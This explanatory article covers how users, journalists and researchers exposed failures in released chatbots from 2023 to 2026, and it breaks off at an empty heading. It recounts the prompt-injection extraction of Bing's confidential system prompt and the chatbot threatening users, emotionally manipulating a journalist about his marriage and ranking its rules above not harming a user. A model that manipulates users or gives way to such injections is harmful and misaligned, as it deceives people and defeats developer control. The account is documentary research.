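# How the public finds failures in released AI chatbots, 2023 to 2026

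## How chatbots are tested before release and how the public tests them afterwards

Public probing is the uncoordinated testing of a released AI chatbot by users, journalists and independent researchers who share what they find. Since early 2023 it has exposed serious faults in Google's Bard and its successor Gemini, Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. The faults often surfaced within days of release, even though the developers had tested the products first.

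The public finds failures that tests before release missed. Much of the reason is how developers assemble a chatbot, what each kind of test can measure, and how much larger the public is than a test team. Carelessness may also explain part of it.

### The layers of a chatbot

A chatbot is made up of several layers of software. The bottom layer is the base model, a neural network that the developer has trained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. A base model only continues text, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Further training, called post-training, shapes how the chatbot answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. Engineers first fine-tune the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then they run reinforcement learning, in which the model generates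 responses to a prompt, reward signals score each one, and an update makes the model more likely to produce highly scored responses and less likely to produce poorly scored ones. OpenAI combines many reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written principles and liked by users. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's final behaviour.

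Besides the model, a chatbot has a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation and that the user usually never sees. Because it is ordinary text, an employee can rewrite it in minutes without retraining the model. Search and memory also give the model web pages that the chatbot has just retrieved and notes from the user's earlier conversations. Filters, often separate programs, screen the user's message or the chatbot's answer and can block either.

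Each layer can change independently. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year, each with new post-training. When one of them went wrong in April 2025, the company edited the system prompt on a Sunday night and began a rollback to the previous version the next day. Search results change with the web, even when the developer does nothing.

A test result therefore applies to one particular combination of layers. Researchers often work through the API, the interface programmers use to query a model directly, which can bypass the consumer app's system prompt and memory. The same model may behave well through the API and badly in the app, or the reverse. Results also go out of date. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading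 within days or weeks.

### The checks before release

Pre-release testing differs between developers. OpenAI published its own process in May 2025, after an update that flattered users had passed through it. The process includes all the usual kinds of checks.

An offline evaluation is a fixed set of test prompts that staff run on a model before users see it. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the prompts stay the same, the developer can compare the new version with the old one, but only on tasks that somebody thought to include.

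Spot checks are less structured: experienced staff talk to the new model at length and judge how it behaves in practice. OpenAI informally calls this a "vibe check" and admits that it is partly a matter of taste. A spot check can catch an oddity that no metric covers, but it produces an impression, which is hard to weigh against measured results.

Safety evaluations test whether a model meets the developer's standard for harm. At OpenAI in 2025, the evaluations that could stop a launch mostly covered malicious users seeking direct help with something harmful. Staff also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health, and checked the most advanced models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or bioweapons. The company also evaluated hallucination (confidently making things up) and deception, but used those evaluations more to track progress than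 to hold back a release.

In red teaming, appointed testers from inside or outside the company deliberately try to make the model fail. They choose prompts they expect to cause a failure, so a success shows the developer that a determined person can make the model fail, but not how often ordinary users will run into the problem.

The last step is the A/B test, in which the developer gives a small share of users the new version and compares their behaviour and ratings with those of other users. Unlike in the earlier tests, the prompts come from real use. The developer records thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measure whether people like the new version, so a wrong answer that pleases its reader counts in the model's favour.

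OpenAI reports its safety testing for big launches in a system card, a public document that describes a model's tests and known risks. But Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) write in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most evaluations before release provide limited evidence about how often a model will behave badly once the public is using it.

### How public probing works

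People were testing software this way before chatbots became popular. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen, DeVos and colleagues studied several cases and divided the process into four phases: someone starts it, others become aware of the problem, people form and test hypotheses, and, ideally, someone fixes the fault. In one case, a researcher named Madland posted a picture on Twitter of himself and a Black colleague, and Twitter's software cropped the preview to show only Madland. He posted that too, and other users uploaded their own pictures to see which faces the software kept, building on one another's results and offering counter-evidence. Twitter said it had tested the software for bias before using it.

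Public testing of a chatbot usually starts when someone gets an odd answer, often while using the product for something else, and posts a screenshot. Screenshots are weak evidence because they are easy to forge, and a genuine one may leave out earlier messages the user wrote to get that answer.

Other people try to reproduce a reported failure by typing the same prompt, then vary it to find out which words matter and whether the fault extends to related subjects. Chatbots normally choose their words partly at random, which makes failures harder to reproduce. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour, and they found many prompts for which that chance is small but not zero. If a prompt produces the bad answer 5% of the time and ten people each try it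 once, there is about a 60% chance that none of them will see it. Their memory settings may also differ from the first user's, and the developer may already have changed the system prompt. A failed reproduction is therefore weak evidence that the original report was false. If strangers on separate accounts get the same strange answer, however, forgery is no longer a plausible explanation.

Journalists then repeat the test and ask the company about it, which brings a larger audience and usually an official reply. The company may confirm the fault, dispute it (for example, by arguing that users provoked the answer on purpose) or fix it. If it fixes the fault without announcing it, outsiders can no longer reproduce the fault, and the early screenshots become the main record.

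Shen and colleagues suggest that amateurs find failures specialists missed because people use software in unforeseen ways, and because testers' own backgrounds shape what they test, since people tend to look for the harms they already know about. They describe a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software. After release, the team learned from users that the software was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches", a kind of bias they had not looked for.

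### What a formal audit adds

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its information is accurate or that the organisation meets applicable standards. Public probing meets some parts of this definition well and others not at all.

An audit has a scope set in advance. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including security, how managers make safety decisions, and AI systems that only employees use. Public testing covers whatever people happen to try. It spans a very wide range of languages, subjects and user temperaments, but it reaches only the released product.

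Auditors and users also judge chatbots by different standards. Auditors compare what they find with a law, good industry practice or the company's own safety policy. Users have no agreed standard, so one person may post a response as a scandal while another regards it as a joke. Sometimes the developer's published principles serve as a standard, because users can quote them back to the company.

The audits that Brundage and colleagues propose rely on non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, whereas the public sees only prompts and answers. People can often tell from these that something is wrong, but an answer alone seldom shows whether the cause lies in post-training, the system prompt or a page that the search tool retrieved. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the developer knew about the fault before release.

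An audit also ends in a report that sets out its scope, reasoning and conclusions, whereas public testing leaves scattered posts. People share the bizarre answers and not the many ordinary ones, so there is no total to compare the failures against. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sift 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and kept 575,000 about harms from AI, including worries as well as actual incidents. When two of the researchers checked a sample, about 70% of the posts the model had selected were in fact about such harms. Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and more educated than the general population, and the team had chosen forums where complaints about AI were common. Such a collection can give early warning of a new kind of problem, but it can't be used to measure how often a chatbot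 fails.

Finally, companies have to respond to audits. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). If the auditor's opinion is not positive, the company has one month to adopt measures in response to the recommendations or justify not following them, according to the legal text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission brought ChatGPT under these rules as a search engine. The audits and other duties will apply to its search function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), and the company has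 until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Developers face no such deadline when users post screenshots of a failure, and they respond if staying silent would be too embarrassing or lose them too many customers.

### The arithmetic of scale

If a failure occurs with probability p in any one conversation, n independent tests will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A developer that runs 10,000 tests therefore has only about a 9.5% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations. After release, ten million conversations will produce about 100 cases of the same failure. Jones and colleagues put the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so a leading chatbot can reach ten million conversations very quickly. Many users who encounter a failure never post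 about it, but if one in twenty does, those 100 cases will lead to about five posts.

The same sum for other failure rates shows how sharply the odds turn:

| Failure rate per conversation | Chance that 10,000 tests show it at least once | Expected cases in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
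| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 10 |

Each prompt has its own probability of causing a failure. Jones and colleagues therefore calculate the risk of at least one failure in n queries as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability that query i causes a failure. A few prompts with unusually high probabilities often account for much of this risk, and a small test set may contain none of them.

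If a chatbot passes all n tests, the statistical rule of three puts its true failure rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate p at which n tests would have only a 5% chance of showing no failure, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, so p ≈ 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to doctors for complications they had not yet seen in their patients, provided that n is above 30. Under this rule, a chatbot that passes 10,000 tests could still have a failure rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or 3,000 failures in ten million conversations. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 tests without a failure.

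Even the rule of three is optimistic, because it assumes that testers recognise a failure the first time it appears. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, and assumed they would be sure to notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. Allowing for as many as ten new kinds at once, they could rule out rates above roughly 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three alone would have given a limit of about 1 in 233,000.

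These figures assume that the tests are independent, and ten thousand prompts that staff have written around the same few themes give much less information than ten thousand independent ones. More important, the figures assume that the test prompts resemble real use. Suppose a chatbot goes wrong in 1 of every 100 conversations about ending a friendship, and such conversations make up 1 in 1,000 of the total. The overall failure rate is again 1 in 100,000. A test set that leaves the subject out will never reveal the fault, however large it is. A tester who suspected a problem with this subject and ran 300 conversations on it would have a 95% chance of catching the fault. This is why a few users following up one strange answer can find a fault that a huge set of prompts on other subjects misses. In the cases from 2023 to 2026, users repeatedly had conversations unlike the ones that developers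 had tested.

Test prompts can also differ from real ones in ways the model can detect. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and asked it to tell tests from genuine use. It classed between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations, relying largely on clues such as exam-style questions. This doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests. But if a model does behave better when it spots one, developers will measure a lower p than users will encounter, and running more tests of the same kind will make the estimate more precise without correcting that error.

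## Outsiders check the launch demonstrations, from February 2023

Outsiders often start checking a chatbot before they can use it, because developers announce new products with videos, advertisements and charts that anyone can examine. In February 2023 Google and Microsoft presented rival chatbots within a day of each other, and outsiders found wrong answers in both demonstrations. The chatbots had actually given those answers, and the companies had chosen them as good examples. In December 2023 a Google video gave viewers the impression that its Gemini model could follow live video and speech, but the capability was staged, and the model had not done what viewers thought they saw. In August 2025 OpenAI presented GPT-5 with charts whose bars did not match their numbers. This was an error in how the company reported its tests, and it isn't evidence of how well the model did in them.

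### Google's advertisement for Bard

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023 and posted a short animation on Twitter in which someone asks it which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope would suit a nine-year-old. Bard's answer had three points. Two were right, according to *James Webb Telescope question costs Google $100 billion* (Howell, 2023), but the third wrongly credited the telescope with "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system".

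Several astronomers posted corrections. The Verge's *Google's AI chatbot Bard makes factual error in first demo* (2023) quotes some of them, including the astrophysicist Grant Tremblay and Bruce Macintosh, director of the University of California Observatories. Macintosh pointed out that he had imaged such a planet 14 years before Webb's launch.

Readers needed some knowledge of astronomy to spot the error, but they could confirm it with a single page on NASA's website. NASA's *2M1207 b* (2010) shows the first image of an exoplanet, a planet outside the solar system. The Very Large Telescope in Chile took the image in 2004, long before Webb launched in December 2021, and a year of further observations confirmed that the object was a planet.

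The error may have come from a misread announcement. In September 2022, NASA (2022) reported that astronomers had "for the first time" used Webb to take a direct image of an exoplanet. The same post mentions earlier exoplanet images from the Hubble telescope, so this was a first only for Webb, but a reader who missed that would arrive at Bard's claim. PetaPixel's *Google’s Bard AI Chatbot Shares False Photo ‘Fact’ in its Debut* (2023) reports that Google Search gave the same wrong answer when asked who took the first photo of an exoplanet, and takes this as a sign that Bard relied on the search engine. Both explanations could be true, but Google has confirmed neither.

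Google's spokesperson said the episode highlighted "the importance of a rigorous testing process", and that the company was starting a Trusted Tester programme that week to combine outside feedback with its own tests. Google had therefore published the advertisement before it had much, if any, feedback from that programme. Bard gave another doubtful answer in a second video, about when the constellation Orion is visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Can ChatGPT-like Generative Models Guarantee Factual Accuracy?* that Bard's dates conflicted with several sources and that Bard had ignored the difference between the northern and southern hemispheres.

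### How much of the $100 billion was due to the error

Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value on Wednesday 8 February, the day the error became news. Many accounts attribute that loss to one wrong sentence. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of AI incidents, lists the loss among the financial consequences of the Bard case.

The evidence that the error caused the fall in Google's shares is weak. Inquirer's *Google stocks drop after AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in promo* (2023), a Reuters report, gives the error as one of several reasons. Google had also held an event in Paris that morning that failed to impress, and investors were worried that the company was losing ground to Microsoft. Reuters had pointed out the error just before the event began, so the effects of the error and the event on that day's share price cannot be separated. According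 to MarketBeat's *Did the Market Overreact to Google's Bard AI Presentation?*, the shares fell 7.68% on the Wednesday and another 4.29% on the Thursday, when the error was already public. The headline of Gulf Business' *Alphabet falls most in three months* also implies that the shares had fallen at least as far in a single day the previous autumn, before Google announced Bard.

Microsoft's shares rose about 3% on the same Wednesday. Its own demonstration had been online since the day before and contained many more wrong answers, but nobody had noticed them yet. Investors seem to have been judging which company was ahead, and the Bard error probably strengthened a view that many of them already held. The error may have caused anywhere from a small to a large part of the fall in Alphabet's shares.

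### Brereton's check of the Bing demonstration

At its launch event on 7 February, Microsoft showed a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Microsoft (2023) promised that the new Bing "cites all its sources". It also promised that users of its Edge browser could ask for a summary of a long financial report and then for a comparison with a competitor's. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president, demonstrated this with the accounts of two clothing companies, Gap and Lululemon.

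Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher on search engines, published *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) on his blog the following Monday, 13 February. He told CNBC, in a story reposted by Newsio (2023), that he had not set out to look for errors but found them when he examined the answers more closely to compare the two companies' launches. He opened the pages that Bing had cited and checked whether they supported the answer. OnMSFT's *Bing Chat demo was filled with mistakes of its own, says report* (2023) noted that he had no complaint about the first three queries, which were about Mexican painters, Super Bowl parties and whether a love seat would fit in a Honda.

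Mehdi had asked Bing for the pros and cons of the three best-selling vacuum cleaners for pet hair. For one handheld Bissell model, Bing listed weak suction, a short cord of 16 feet and enough noise to scare pets. Brereton found no mention of weak suction or noise in the article that Bing had cited, and the model in that article was cordless. He later added that Bissell sells a corded version under the same name, and Willison (2023), in *Bing*, confirmed that its cord is 16 feet long. Bing had apparently mixed up the two versions, so at least part of what Brereton had first called invention was true of the corded one, although the cited article still did not support Bing's answer.

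Bing recommended five places for a night out in Mexico City. It described one, Primer Nivel, as popular with a young crowd, but the most recent review Brereton could find was from 2016. It described another, El Almacen, as having no ratings or reviews, although Google listed 500, and it left out that the bar is one of the city's oldest gay bars. Brereton could not find the website where, according to Bing, customers could book a table at Cecconi's Bar. He was unsure about the opening hours of El Marra and accepted the description of Guadalajara de Noche. Zhao and colleagues compared the hours with listings on restaurant and travel sites and found errors for all three bars they checked, including Guadalajara de Noche. Those listings may themselves be out of date, so the comparison of hours is the least certain part of either check.

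Brereton called the summary of Gap's quarterly results "by far the worst mistake" in the demonstration. Bing's first sentence gave total sales correctly, but it then put Gap's operating margin, the share of sales left as profit after operating costs, at 5.9% excluding one-off items. The correct figure was 3.9%, according to the results Gap Inc. (2022) had published in November. Gap had made an adjusted operating profit of $156 million on sales of $4.04 billion. A 5.9% margin would have meant a profit of about $238 million, roughly 50% higher.

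Other figures were also wrong, both in the summary and in Bing's table comparing Gap with Lululemon. The last column below comes from Gap's results and those of lululemon (2022).

| Item | Bing's answer | Company's own results |
|---|---|---|
| Gap, adjusted operating margin | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap, adjusted earnings per share | $0.42 | $0.71 |
| Gap, cash | $1.4 billion | $679 million |
| Gap, sales forecast | growth in the low double digits | a mid-single-digit fall in the next quarter |
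| Lululemon, gross margin | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| Lululemon, operating margin | 20.7% | 19.0% |
| Lululemon, earnings per share | $1.65 | $2.00 |

Zhao and colleagues counted six of the twelve figures in the comparison table as wrong, three for each company. Brereton also marked Gap's inventory as wrong. Checking these numbers took patience and enough familiarity with accounts to tell an adjusted figure from an unadjusted one, but no technical training, since listed companies publish their results.

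Even careful checkers confused adjusted and unadjusted figures. Bing said Gap's merchandise margin had fallen by 370 basis points (3.7 percentage points), and Brereton replied that the adjusted fall was 480. Gap's results give 480 before the adjustment and 370 after it, so Bing was right on this point. Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*, also corrected Bing's operating margin for Lululemon to 19.4%, which was the adjusted figure for the same quarter a year earlier. Bing's answers still contained errors, and readers can find both those and the checkers' mistakes because the companies' accounts are public.

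### Why a cited source did not prevent the errors

A chatbot can get numbers wrong even with the right report in front of it. As Zhao and colleagues explain, a language model still writes its answer word by word and does not copy facts out of the document. The document makes the correct figure more likely but does not guarantee it, and a wrong margin reads as smoothly as the right one. In Gap's case Bing had the correct document, so the error most likely arose when the model wrote the summary. Brereton was more cautious about some of the forecasts. Bing gave Gap an expected operating margin of about 7%, which does not appear in the results, but he allowed that the figure might have come from a different document.

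Zhao and colleagues also examined twelve examples published by Microsoft and found at least 21 statements with no basis in the sources Bing cited. In the demonstration video, Bing included the rock singer Gackt in a list of top Japanese poets, but the page it cited described him as a musician and actor and did not mention poetry.

### Why the errors went unnoticed for six days

Nearly 100 journalists and analysts attended Microsoft's event, according to *4 key takeaways after using Microsoft’s OpenAI-powered search* (Oreskovic, 2023). Microsoft did not stream the event live but put the video online the same day (OnMSFT, 2023, *The webcast for today’s “new Bing” announcement is up, watch it now*), so anybody could have checked the answers from then on.

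The kind of error is probably part of the explanation. Bard had made one short claim that contradicted something many astronomers knew by heart, in an advertisement that had more than a million views by the time Reuters reported on it. Hardly anyone knows Gap's operating margin, so to catch that mistake a viewer had to pause the video, find the company's November results and compare them line by line. Bing's answers were also fluent and came with links to sources. Gordon suggests that people tend to trust well-written answers, and a link may add to that trust even if nobody follows it. Brereton was harsher, saying that everyone had "jumped on the Bing hype train" without checking anything.

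Mehdi told the audience that the searches were real but that his team had recorded them the day before to spare viewers the typing, so staff could have compared the Gap summary with Gap's results before the event. Willison found it baffling that the mistakes had survived into such an important presentation, and asked whether anyone had thought to check the examples. A Microsoft spokesperson did not answer that question in a reply to OnMSFT, but said that the company had analysed the reports, that it expected the system to make mistakes during the preview period, and that users' feedback would help the models improve.

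### The Gemini video of December 2023

In December 2023 Google introduced Gemini, a family of models that can process text, images and sound. A launch video called *Hands-on with Gemini* showed a person drawing while the model commented. It recognised a squiggly line, followed the drawing as more lines appeared, identified a duck and offered facts about ducks. The model seemed to be watching the video and listening to the person in real time.

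Bloomberg reported that Google had instead made the demonstration by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of Bard, defended the video at a conference on 11 December. She called it "completely real" and said that all the prompts and responses were real too (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Google had shortened some parts, and the video included a note about that.

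Hsiao's defence and Bloomberg's report can both be true. If someone gives the model a still picture of a half-finished duck with a typed question, and the model answers correctly, both the prompt and the response are real. But this task is much easier than the one viewers thought they saw, because a person has already picked out the frame that matters, the typed question may contain hints that a spoken remark would not, and the model doesn't have to follow a moving scene. Viewers could tell from the note about shortened parts that Gemini was slower than it looked, but not that it had received a different kind of input.

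Outsiders found this fault harder to establish than a wrong answer. Checking the facts about the duck would not reveal it, because they could all be correct and the demonstration would still mislead. The public also couldn't try the same thing on Gemini Ultra, Google's most advanced version, which was not due for release until the following year. Bard was then running on a weaker version, Gemini Pro. The useful evidence was an account of how Google had made the video, and a journalist's ability to get information about a company mattered more for this than knowledge of AI.

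### The GPT-5 charts of August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in a livestream on 7 August 2025, using bar charts to compare its test scores with those of older models. Viewers soon posted screenshots of a chart of coding scores. Landymore described the errors in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*. The bar for GPT-5's score of 52.8% was nearly twice as tall as the bar for the 69.1% scored by OpenAI's earlier model o3. The o3 bar was also level with the one for GPT-4o, which had scored only 30.8%.

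FlowingData pointed out that another chart in the livestream, showing how often models deceive, had a shorter bar for 50.0 than for 47.4. This made the model with the higher rate look less deceptive than the other.

Viewers needed no specialist skill or outside record to find these faults, because they could see that a bar and its label did not match in each chart. They could not tell which was wrong, since the designer may have drawn the bar at the wrong height or put the wrong number on a correct bar. Only OpenAI's own test results could settle that, and outsiders had to rely on the company to publish them correctly. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "a mega chart screwup" the same day, and the company corrected the charts in its blog post. Landymore suggested that OpenAI was trying to make a lower score look better. A careless mistake seems more likely, since the numbers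 printed on the chart showed the true order of the coding scores.

### Why a demonstration is easier to check than a chatbot in use

Evidence published by the developer avoids most of the problems with user screenshots. Nobody could accuse Brereton of forging Bing's answer about Gap or provoking it with a trick question, since Microsoft had chosen the question and shown the answer on its own stage. Everyone who watched the video saw the same words, so nobody had to reproduce the answer to confirm it. The evidence also tends to remain available after the developer corrects an error. OpenAI's faulty charts were still in the livestream recording after the company had fixed its blog post. A demonstration is also short enough for one person to check nearly all of it in a few evenings.

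Such a short demonstration limits what anyone can conclude about the product. Suppose a chatbot gives a wrong answer to 5% of questions, and its developer shows twelve answers without checking them. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. A single error like Bard's is therefore weak evidence of how often a chatbot is wrong, although 21 unsupported statements in twelve examples are much harder to explain by chance.

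How Microsoft chose its examples also affects what they show about Bing's usual accuracy. If it picked the most accurate answers it could find, ordinary users would have had to expect worse. But the examples may have been fairly typical if Microsoft picked them for looking impressive and didn't compare them with their sources. Bing's errors about Gap's accounts suggest that Microsoft did the latter, so they are better evidence of how it prepared the launch than of Bing's usual error rate.

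Developers also choose demonstration questions that they expect to go well, and the exchanges are usually short and friendly. Checking every figure in Microsoft's video would not have shown how Bing behaved when someone argued with it for an hour. The first users from the waiting list were discovering that behavior by the time Brereton published his post.

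## Bing Chat's leaked instructions and hostile replies, February 2023

Microsoft opened a limited preview of the new Bing on 7 February 2023 and gradually admitted people from a waiting list. Within ten days, these early users had extracted the chatbot's confidential system prompt and posted exchanges in which it insulted and threatened them, and Microsoft had limited each conversation to five questions. Users did not know for certain which model they were testing. On 14 March, the day OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the preview had run on an early version of that model from the start, GeekWire reported.

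### Two students obtain the system prompt

On 8 February Kevin Liu, a Stanford University student, got the chatbot to print its system prompt, according to Ars Technica's *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). He used prompt injection, typing text that the model treats as a new instruction overriding the developer's. This works because the model receives the system prompt and the user's messages as one continuous text and depends on its training to tell whose instructions take priority.

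The system prompt gave the chatbot the code name Sydney, which it was not to disclose. The chatbot was to give informative and logical answers, refuse to tell jokes that could hurt a group of people, and avoid infringing copyright in books and song lyrics. Willison (2023) published an extract that also required it to refuse any request to reveal or change its rules, because they were "confidential and permanent".

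The chatbot was far more likely to be copying these rules from a fixed text in its input than making them up. On 9 February, another university student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by a different method, pretending to be a developer at OpenAI. Language models can make up plausible rules when asked for secret ones, but two invented lists should have differed, because a chatbot's wording is partly random and the two students' requests led up to the answer in different ways. If an invented list had just 50 places where either of two wordings was equally likely, two such lists would match in all 50 with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion.

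The argument has a weakness in this case, because Liu had got the text a day earlier and a chatbot that can search the web might have found a copy online instead of reading it from its own input. On 14 February, Caitlin Roulston, Microsoft's director of communications, confirmed that the text was genuine and called it part of "an evolving list of controls".

By 10 February Liu's original message no longer worked. He told Ars Technica he would be surprised if Microsoft had done more than slightly adjust a filter. He then reached the system prompt again by another method.

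The leak did little direct harm, and most of the rules were unremarkable. But it gave other users a name to ask about and showed them what the developer had wanted the chatbot to do, which outsiders seldom know. They could see, for instance, that the chatbot broke the rule about its code name. When a journalist asked it on 14 February whether its code name was Sydney, it asked how he knew.

### Arguments, threats and a declaration of love

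More people came off the waiting list in the second week, and some got into arguments with the chatbot. Fortune (2023) reported that it insisted the year was 2022 and told testers who corrected it to change their attitude. A GeekWire reporter watched it do advanced research unprompted and then repeat basic mistakes while denying that it was wrong. Willison collected hostile exchanges on 15 February under the headline "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

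The best-known exchange appeared the next day in The New York Times. In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) described two hours with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February, and the newspaper published the whole transcript. A week earlier, Roose had written that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

Roose first asked the chatbot about its name, rules and abilities. He then brought up the psychologist Carl Jung's idea of a shadow self, the part of a person that holds hidden desires. The chatbot replied that it did not know whether it had one. Roose asked it to try to imagine one and to be as unfiltered as possible. It agreed, adding that this was "not the real me" and "just an experiment", and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive. When Roose pressed further, it described engineering a deadly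 virus and stealing nuclear access codes. A safety filter deleted that message just after it appeared.

After about an hour the chatbot told Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. When Roose replied that he was happily married, it said that he was not, that he and his wife did not love each other, and that their Valentine's Day dinner had been boring. He tried to change the subject by asking for help buying a rake. The chatbot helped competently, with links, then went back to asking for his love.

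Roose admitted that he had deliberately pushed the chatbot to test its limits. This is a fair defence of Microsoft for the first hour, when he asked for dark fantasies and the chatbot supplied them, labelled as make-believe. The second hour is harder to excuse. He had not asked for a declaration of love and repeatedly objected to it, yet the chatbot kept telling him false things about his marriage, which a lonely or unstable user might have taken seriously. Microsoft had evidently prepared more thoroughly for dangerous information than for a chatbot that mistreated its user, since the filter removed a message about viruses and nuclear codes but did nothing about an hour of emotional pressure.

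### Microsoft's diagnosis and other explanations

Microsoft published its diagnosis on the evening of 15 February, just before Roose's column appeared. The Bing team wrote in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies outside its "designed tone". The team gave two causes. Very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes answered in the tone of the user's messages. The team thought the second problem took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it.

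Both causes make sense given how a language model works. At each turn the model receives the whole conversation so far and continues it, so its input includes old questions and its own earlier replies along with the new question. Once the chatbot has written one wounded or affectionate message, the most natural continuation is another, and each further message adds to the pattern. Post-training is supposed to keep the chatbot's manner steady despite this.

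Mirroring explains the chatbot's replies about its shadow self well, since Roose had set the tone, but it explains the declarations of love less well, because he was trying to calm the conversation. The chatbot's own previous messages seem more likely than his to have influenced those declarations.

The transcript is also consistent with the threshold of 15 questions but cannot confirm it. The chatbot first said it wanted to be free in reply to Roose's sixteenth message, which was also the first in which he asked it to be unfiltered. The reply could therefore reflect the length of the session, the request or both, and Microsoft did not publish failure rates for sessions of different lengths that would separate these effects. Kevin Scott, the company's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why the chatbot had declared its love. He said only that, in general, the further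 a user leads a model down a "hallucinatory path", the further it moves from reality.

Some outsiders suspected that Microsoft had released the model with too little post-training. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft early in 2023 against putting GPT-4 into Bing without training it further, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing*. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the relationship, at a time when the two companies were competing for some of the same customers. OpenAI's side therefore had a motive to tell the story this way, although the warning matches the failure fairly closely.

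The explanations differ a good deal in how well anyone has established them:

| Explanation | Who put it forward | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden prompt told the chatbot that it was Sydney | Liu and von Hagen | Microsoft confirmed the text on 14 February 2023 |
| Long sessions confused the model | Microsoft | The company's diagnosis, without published data |
| The model mirrored the user's tone | Microsoft | The company's diagnosis, without published data |
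| The prompt controlled much of the chatbot's behaviour | Willison | An outsider's inference |
| The model drew on science fiction about AI seducing humans | Roose | An outsider's guess |
| The model had too little post-training | Outside commentators | An inference, with some support from unnamed insiders |

### How the chatbot came to read about itself

By mid-February, the chatbot's web searches could return articles about the leak, and the text of those articles was then added to the model's input along with the conversation. The model had no memory of what it had written to other users, but its searches could also return what those users had published about it.

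Roose's transcript probably shows the chatbot using information about the leak that it had found online. He mentioned only that its code name had become widely known and asked for its operating instructions. The chatbot replied that hackers had tricked it and leaked some of them online. When von Hagen asked the chatbot for its opinion of him, it found his posts about the leak, called him a potential threat and wrote that its rules mattered more than not harming him. *Notes from Bing Chat* (Willison, 2024) lists an Ars Technica report of 14 February that the chatbot reacted badly when a user gave it the site's article about the leak.

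A chatbot can do this without self-awareness. The system prompt identified the model as Sydney, and the articles described how people had tricked Sydney. Given both, a program that continues text will quite likely write as the injured party.

Matching reports from strangers became weaker evidence of a fault in the product itself, because by the second week some users may have been seeing the effect of press coverage that the chatbot had just retrieved. Each new article could add to that effect. Microsoft could not have tested the chatbot on those articles before release, because nobody had written them yet. But it could have planted invented ones in the search results, such as a news story accusing the chatbot of lying, and watched how the model responded.

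### What Microsoft's tests missed

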